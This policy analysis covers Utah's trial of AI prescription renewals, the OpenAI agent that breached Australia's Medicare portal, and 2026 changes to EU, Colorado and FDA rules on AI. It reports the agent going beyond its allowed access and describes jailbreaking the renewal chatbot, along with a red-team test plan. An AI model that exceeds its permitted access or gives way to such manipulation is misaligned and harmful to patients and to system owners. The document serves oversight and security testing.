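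Nonalgorithmic recounts that KUER, a public radio station, published the count of 2,317 requests on 22 October 2026, using data the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. The AI completed at most about a quarter of the requests, which seems inconsistent with a 72% recommendation rate. The two figures may be shares of different totals, since some people probably asked for a drug that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or gave up partway. Until Doctronic or the state publishes a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how many patients the limits blocked, or how many of those patients ran out of medicine.

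Nonalgorithmic also reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If physicians reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals, that is slightly over 2%, close to the 3% in the May results. It isn't clear whether Doctronic's physicians or the state's reviewers raised these concerns. Doctronic has said publicly that there have been no adverse events, but with fewer than 600 renewals, the true rate could still be about one in 200.

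In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since started one with ten volunteer clinicians, and its slides for the state medical board list outside validation of the company's data as an improvement to the trial. The state has made less progress on measuring benefits. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotal evidence of them, such as praise for the 24-hour service and the choice of languages.

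### The limit on what the system can see

The drug list controls which medicines the AI can renew, but it can't ensure that a listed medicine is still right for the patient. According to a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Suppose a hospital doctor tells a patient to stop taking a tablet, but nobody cancels the old prescription. The database still shows it as valid, so if the patient has forgotten or misunderstood the instruction, nothing prompts the AI to escalate the renewal.

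In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted much of this criticism. The prescription database does not reliably include blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes about stopped drugs, all of which a full medical record may contain. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

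It had a reasonable defence, though, since ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from the pharmacy's own records, without the prescriber's approval. A fair comparison is with these practices, not with a careful doctor reading the whole record. But as the memo notes, a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face and may remember them.

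The office considered allowing a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It chose a softer rule, under which Doctronic recommends one of these and records why anyone declines. It was mainly worried about access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That figure overstates the problem, because the strict rule would have excluded only patients who had no retrievable record and also refused the appointment. Excluding them may be too strict for an allergy tablet, but it seems justified for an anticoagulant.

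The memo proposes tighter rules for some drugs. Before renewing the anticoagulants apixaban or rivaroxaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. These patients would also need regular physician visits and current blood test results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

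These proposals seem inconsistent with the memo's statement that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. They also show that the original list was too broad. Several Utah clinicians had checked it before launch, yet it included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The office proposed removing flecainide after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about the list. The state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

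### Whether the limit answers the security test

MedCity News (2026) reported in March that security researchers had got Doctronic's public chatbot to give dangerous drug advice. The reply was that the chatbot could not authorise such prescriptions. In its update on the trial, the state similarly said that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and pointed to the hard stop on controlled drugs.

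For prescriptions of controlled drugs, limiting the system's authority is a good answer if the hard stop is in separate software that the model can't override. The system also can't change a dose, which offers similar protection for the drugs on the list. Attacks on medical models often succeed in laboratory tests, so the model's output alone should never be enough to release a drug.

Limits on what the system can prescribe don't protect someone who believes the chatbot's bad advice. A person with leftover painkillers at home can follow bad advice about the dose without needing a prescription. The agreement covers only renewals, so its limits don't apply to the much larger chat service. Doctronic reported more than 14 million chats and tens of thousands of users a day in its proposal to the state, while the trial received about 2,300 requests in nine months.

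It is also only a partial answer for the 190 permitted drugs. A patient who wants more of a drug than is safe could lie about side effects, or might find wording that makes the AI ignore them. The identity check, the prescription database and the cap on renewals would limit the damage to a few months' supply of something a doctor once prescribed to that person, but that could still be serious with an anticoagulant. Security tests are about people who try to misuse the system, and the state's phrase "typical users" leaves them out.

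An independent tester could settle much of this by attacking the renewal system itself with fictitious patients. The tester should try to obtain a drug that isn't on the list, a higher dose, a renewal for someone else, and a renewal for a patient who reports bleeding. The first three attempts should fail every time, because ordinary software can block them. The fourth depends on the AI's judgement unless separate software acts on the patient's answers, so the tester should try it the most times.

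### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a 20 April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

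The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had vetted the trial, and the state could modify or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). A critic interviewed by KUER wanted the state to suspend the trial and redesign it to produce useful long-term information, and warned that moving too fast could add to a public backlash.

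The state had the better argument about immediate danger. While a physician checks each renewal, suspension would prevent only the errors that the physician misses. But the letter was mainly about whether the AI should ever work without that check, and on that point the state mostly promised to look at the data. The board was also right that the state should have consulted it earlier, as the removal of flecainide suggests. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, which discusses new proposals before the state approves them.

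It is also unresolved who is accountable for a bad renewal. Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the state says on its FAQ page that this physician is accountable and that licensing standards are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. In May the office objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office now prohibits companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

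### Expansion to other companies

While Doctronic's trial is still running, Utah has authorised Legion Health to renew some psychiatric medicines and August AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the Legion trial by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported further trials in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Stanford Law School says Doctronic is in talks to move into Arizona and Wyoming.

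The acne trial, run by Nolla Health, is a bigger step than another list of renewals because its AI diagnoses the patient and recommends a first treatment, with no earlier doctor's decision to rely on. The state has compensated by limiting the trial to mild acne and approved creams and gels, with a doctor reviewing every case. This is a sensible trade because a wrong acne cream usually causes a rash, whereas a wrong renewal of a heart drug can kill, even though renewing a drug seems the more modest task.

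The state's rule is that the evidence it requires "rises with the risk". It would be easier to believe the state follows this rule if it published the results that led it from each trial to the next. Mello's warning about scope creep applies to a series of trials as well as a single one. Each new company may have tight limits, while the total number of patients who depend on AI decisions grows without anyone deciding how large it should be.

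### An agent without a short list

General-purpose agents are much harder to contain. An agent with a web browser and a command line can visit any reachable site and run any code it writes, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance, the way they can for the renewal system.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

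The simplest protection would have been a list of permitted sites, enforced by the network rather than by the model. If the portal wasn't on the list, the network would have blocked the agent's requests to it, regardless of the agent's goal or method. An instruction to behave well can't guarantee this, because the agent can misread it or decide that its task justifies an exception.

Other restrictions would have helped in some circumstances:

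- Withholding passwords and access keys stops an agent from logging in as somebody else, but not from exploiting a flaw in the site.
- Requiring approval before the agent logs in or submits a form could stop a breach, provided that the reviewer understands the request.
- Letting the agent read a stored copy of the web keeps it away from live sites altogether, at the cost of missing recent changes.

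An agent that is allowed to read but not write can still do damage. To read a web page, it has to send the site a request, and a carefully written request can exploit a fault in the site.

Limiting agents to a short list of sites would make many of them less useful, because someone who asks for a comparison of health policy in 30 countries can't name every relevant page beforehand. The developer could instead split the work between an agent that searches stored pages and another that runs code in a sandbox with no internet connection. If a job needs a government portal, the portal's operator could provide an account with access to only the necessary tables. This takes more effort than giving one agent access to everything, which is probably why developers are tempted to skip it.

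Narrower permissions would not have fixed the delay in telling the government. The operator of a portal can't repair the fault, check what the intruder saw or warn anyone affected until it knows about the breach. Logging requests to sites not on the list would at least have alerted OpenAI quickly. Utah requires Doctronic to send a monthly report that includes any harm it becomes aware of. A company on the same schedule would have filed two or three reports between June and September. But the operator of a general-purpose agent often has no such agreement with the owners of the systems the agent might enter.

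### Evidence for the next step

Before Utah lets the AI send renewals without prior approval, physicians who don't work for Doctronic should review a random sample of its decisions, both renewals and escalations. They should give their own answer before seeing the AI's. They should have the patient's full record, including the blood tests that the AI couldn't see, or they will miss the same problems it did.

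The sample should include ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, and the reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which came from the AI. If they object to 3% of the AI's renewals and 6% of the clinics', there is a strong case for giving the AI more authority. If they object to 3% of the AI's but only 1% of the clinics', the AI should stay under full review. Agreement with Doctronic's physicians can't show how the AI compares with the clinics, because nobody has measured how good those physicians' decisions are.

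The state also needs to publish a pass mark for each group of medicines. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figures that Doctronic must reach. The list also includes how often the AI approves a request, which doesn't measure safety.

Rare harms will take much longer to rule out. As with security tests, showing that the rate of serious injury is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 renewals without one. At the trial's pace of fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, that would take nearly four years, but the state can extend the trial to three years at most. Researchers could get an earlier indication by running the AI on many thousands of old clinic renewals, since they already know which of those patients later came to harm. The AI couldn't question those patients, so this would test only how it uses their records.

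To measure the benefit, the state could offer the service to a random half of patients about to run out of a listed drug, then compare how many in each half are still taking it three months later. The office's memo cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals can prevent only the share of those deaths caused by renewal delays, and nobody has measured that share in Utah.

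Doctronic should also rehearse a shutdown. The state can end the agreement at any time, but that stops only new renewals, and some patients will already have a 90-day supply at home. If the company discovered that its questions about bleeding had failed for a week, staff could phone everyone affected in an afternoon if the service had a few hundred patients, but with 100,000 they would need an accurate list, an automatic warning and enough clinicians to take the calls. The state could allow the service to grow only as unannounced drills show that Doctronic can reach every affected patient within a day.

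## Whether the law ties duties to the stakes

Utah could limit what Doctronic's AI may do by attaching conditions when it waived state rules for the company. Most companies that use AI for consequential decisions have no such agreement, so their duties come from general law. The EU bases those duties on the kind of product or use, while Colorado bases them on how much a system's output affects a decision about a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers, among other things, whether a doctor can check the software's advice. The EU, Colorado and the FDA all postponed or loosened some of their rules in 2026.

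### The EU sorts systems by product and use

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, as it does for many medical devices. The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and decisions on public benefits. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

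The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells diagnostic software, for example, would have to plan for a tired doctor who accepts every suggestion. The design must let people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The maker must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and protect the system against attacks such as poisoning its training data.

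However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify what share of errors a human overseer must catch. It also has only one high-risk category, whereas car engineers grade hazards in four classes. Largely the same duties apply to a program that ranks applicants for a summer job as to one that decides disability benefits, although the oversight must suit each system's risks and autonomy.

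The 2024 Act applies its high-risk duties directly to medical devices that qualify, alongside the existing device rules, but it covers cars through vehicle law. The Act's full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names four vehicle regulations among the laws it amended. The European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, so a driverless taxi company must follow those rules rather than the Act's own high-risk duties.

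### Sixteen more months

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. The guide adds that legislators rolled back nothing already in force and banned two more practices from 2 December 2026.

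Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the official reasons as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged problems in implementing the Act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators struggled to agree on products that EU safety law already covers, which delayed a deal expected in April.

The obvious criticism is that companies can keep giving AI systems more authority before the duties take effect. This matters more for a hiring program, for example, than for a medical device, which must still pass the existing device rules. A hiring program needs no comparable safety approval, although EU data protection and discrimination law still apply to it.

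The delay could also permanently exempt some systems. Under the 2024 text, most systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If that rule moves with the new dates, a company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to meet the high-risk duties, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

### What Colorado removed and what it kept

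Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in making them. Businesses criticized its broad risk management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The state postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

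| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management programme | Required | Gone |
| Annual impact assessment | Required | Gone |
| Telling people that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| Explaining an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Letting people correct wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

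An impact assessment can find a fault before the system turns anyone down, whereas most of the remaining duties help people afterwards. The new law keeps some prevention by requiring developers to tell their customers about a system's known limitations, uses to avoid and important updates. It also cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, so the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

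The new law is unusually specific about human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A caseworker who signs 200 decisions a day would struggle to meet that standard. But the standard applies only when somebody requests a review of an unfavourable decision, and perhaps few people will.

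### When software "materially influences" a decision

The new law applies only if a system's output *materially influences* a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. If a program ranks them and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the program clearly affects the outcome. If it only summarises each application, without a score or recommendation, the law doesn't apply. The case is harder when the recruiter reads all 200 applications, sees the scores, and says they made no difference. The 2024 law would have covered these scores because it applied to any output *capable* of altering a decision. Under the new wording, someone may have to show what the recruiter would have decided without them. The attorney general may write rules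 with examples and presumptions, and it would be sensible to presume that a score influences anyone who sees it before deciding.

Colorado's law also covers only some high-stakes decisions. It defines a consequential decision as one about access to education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services, or about their terms. The definition excludes a car's automated braking, even though lives can depend on it.

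Health care is on the list, but most providers are exempt. A Colorado hospital covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally has to do little more than tell patients that it uses advanced technologies, though it has further duties for decisions about its own staff and about financial help for patients. HIPAA also covers health insurers, so the exemption appears to include them. If so, this law would give no right to human review to a patient whose insurer used a program like nH Predict to stop paying for care.

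### The FDA's four tests

Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from medical device law in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must pass four tests:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
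- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that passes all four is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it.

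These tests depend more on the doctor's ability to intervene than on the stakes. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can be exempt, because the doctor has time to read the studies behind the ranking. But software that counts white blood cells in an image is a device, even if the count is only a minor part of a routine check-up. After public comment, the health secretary can still apply device rules to software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

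The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The four tests stayed the same, but the agency changed how it applies them.

**Single recommendations.** The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, exempted only software that offered a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts critics' objection that developers had to add artificial choices even where medical guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The FDA still holds that software with a single recommendation fails the third test and is a device. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the new guidance doesn't explain how to judge whether only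 one option is appropriate. The developer will usually make that judgment first, and has a financial reason to decide that only one is.

Urgency used to count against software under both the third and fourth tests, and now counts only under the fourth. This changes little, because a doctor who has to act at once can't check the software's reasoning. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may escape enforcement, but the same software is regulated as an ordinary device if it predicts trouble within 24 hours. FDA staff said at a public meeting in March that not every 24-hour prediction fails the test (the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)).

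Law firms disagree about whether the FDA has dropped its concerns about automation bias and urgency. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) treats them as dropped, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. The guidance supports Cooley, since it still defines automation bias, warns that urgency makes it worse, and uses both points to explain the fourth test.

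A bigger problem is that the fourth test depends on whether a doctor *can* check the advice, not on how often doctors catch mistakes. The trial in Pakistan suggests that software could give doctors ample time and information, pass the test, and still lead them into many of its errors. At the March meeting, FDA staff said the agency had no specific recommendations on what usability testing could show that doctors can review the advice independently.

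### AI that prescribes

The exemption doesn't cover software that deals directly with patients, so a system like Doctronic's would seem to be a device. Reason's January 2026 opinion article *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* reported that the FDA had not moved to regulate or stop the system, largely because the agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. The FDA indeed doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, which explains why Utah could waive its own licensing rules, but that doesn't settle whether software that does a doctor's work is also a device.

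The FDA has cleared one AI agent, UpDoc, that can adjust doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. The company announced the clearance in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, 2026). *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, dates the clearance to December 2025. It describes a language model that handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. But the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI. Perhaps the department doesn't count UpDoc, because fixed rules determine the dose.

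In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Under its approach, each function would be rated by how independently it acts and what happens if its output is wrong. A function that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rate lower than one that starts clot-busting drugs on its own for a stroke. Innolitics reports that functions for patients might rate higher because patients can't check the answer, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Excessive caution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department, would also count as harm.

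The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* comes closer than any of the laws to tying duties to both stakes and authority, but it isn't a rule. It explicitly states that it neither proposes nor implements any policy change.

### One antibiotic under three laws

Suppose a program uses a language model to read a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, then recommends one antibiotic to a doctor. The FDA's guidance has almost the same example.

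In the EU, AI software that guides treatment normally needs an outside assessment under the medical device rules, which makes it high-risk under the 2024 AI Act. Its maker already has to follow the device rules, and from August 2028 would also have to meet the Act's requirements on foreseeable misuse, human oversight and accuracy.

In Colorado, the recommendation would probably materially influence a decision about health care, but a hospital covered by HIPAA would be exempt from every duty to patients except the general notice. Even without the exemption, a patient who received the wrong antibiotic would have no right to a review, because that right applies after a refusal, a reduction in service or worse terms, not after an injury.

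The FDA would regard the program as a device, but would not enforce the rules if only one antibiotic was appropriate and the doctor could check the reasoning. A small change to the program could alter this:

| What the program does | FDA treatment |
|---|---|
| Lists several suitable antibiotics | Not a device |
| Recommends one when only one is appropriate | Device, but no enforcement |
| Recommends one when several would do | Device under the usual rules |
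| Recommends one for suspected sepsis, which needs urgent treatment | Device under the usual rules |
| Analyses the patient's chest X-ray as well | Device under the usual rules |

The EU and Colorado would treat all five versions alike if a hospital used them.

Two of the exemptions may combine to leave a program with no oversight. Colorado also exempts medical devices "subject to oversight" by the FDA, and the second version in the table is legally a device. A cash-only clinic outside HIPAA might argue that Colorado's law doesn't apply because the FDA oversees the program, even though the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules. If the law's wording allows it, Colorado's attorney general could prevent this by stating that the exemption covers only devices for which the FDA enforces its rules.

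### Retreat or repair

The policy changes of 2026 can be read as governments retreating just as AI systems gained authority. The STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting, which the earlier policy would probably have required. The FDA announced its new policy in the same month that Utah's AI began renewing prescriptions. The changes can also be read as governments fixing rules that companies couldn't follow or that made products worse.

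The FDA's change on single recommendations seems mostly to fix a flaw in the earlier policy. If guidelines clearly favour one drug, adding an inferior one to the list protects nobody, and a hurried doctor might choose it. The agency kept its rules for software that analyses images, informs urgent decisions or advises patients. The change would be better if someone other than the developer decided when only one option is appropriate.

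Colorado's new law looks more like a retreat. Its definition of human review is clearer than a duty to manage risk, and more useful to someone who has lost a job or a home. But the state removed impact assessments for all systems, when it could have added that definition and kept a shorter assessment for the systems that could do the most damage. Since the 2024 law never took effect, nobody had a chance to learn which of its duties were unworkable.

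The EU's postponement could turn out to be a reasonable delay or a retreat. The duties are still due to start, and extra time is reasonable if companies and regulators use it to work out how to comply. A second postponement in 2027 would make the case that the EU is retreating much more convincing.

### Counting what the changes cost

Colorado's attorney general must report each January, from 2028, how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how often it gave companies 60 days to fix a violation. But this requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so it guarantees only two reports. The state budgeted $46,190 for the law in its first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. A report of no violations could therefore mean either that companies complied or that the state didn't have enough staff time to investigate.

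Data on decisions would be more useful. Suppose companies using these systems turn down 10,000 people, 200 of them ask for a human review, and reviewers reverse 60 of those refusals, or 30%. As with insurance appeals, the reviewed cases may not be typical. If reviewers also checked 200 randomly chosen unchallenged refusals and reversed ten, then about 5% of all 9,800 unchallenged refusals would probably be wrong, affecting nearly 500 people.

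Colorado could test whether the duties it dropped were worth keeping by paying for impact assessments of a random half of the systems in use and comparing wrong refusals in the two halves. Removing the duties improved the law if the assessed systems did no better, but the state gave up a useful protection if they made, for example, a third fewer wrong refusals.

Looser rules will make injury data harder to get in medicine. Makers of ordinary devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for qualifying software that gives a single recommendation. To get this data, hospitals would have to record the program's version, its advice and what the doctor did, and link these to the patient's outcome. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards for AI "are still looser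 than they should be".

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this trade, partly because pre-sale studies can bankrupt a small company. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them.

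Only large-scale monitoring could detect a modest increase in harm. If one antibiotic prescription in 1,000 normally causes a serious injury, and software raises that to 1.2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 430,000 prescriptions with the software and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single hospital could collect that many quickly. The FDA could ask hospitals to pool their records as a condition of not enforcing its rules against the software, and return to ordinary enforcement if too few of them took part.
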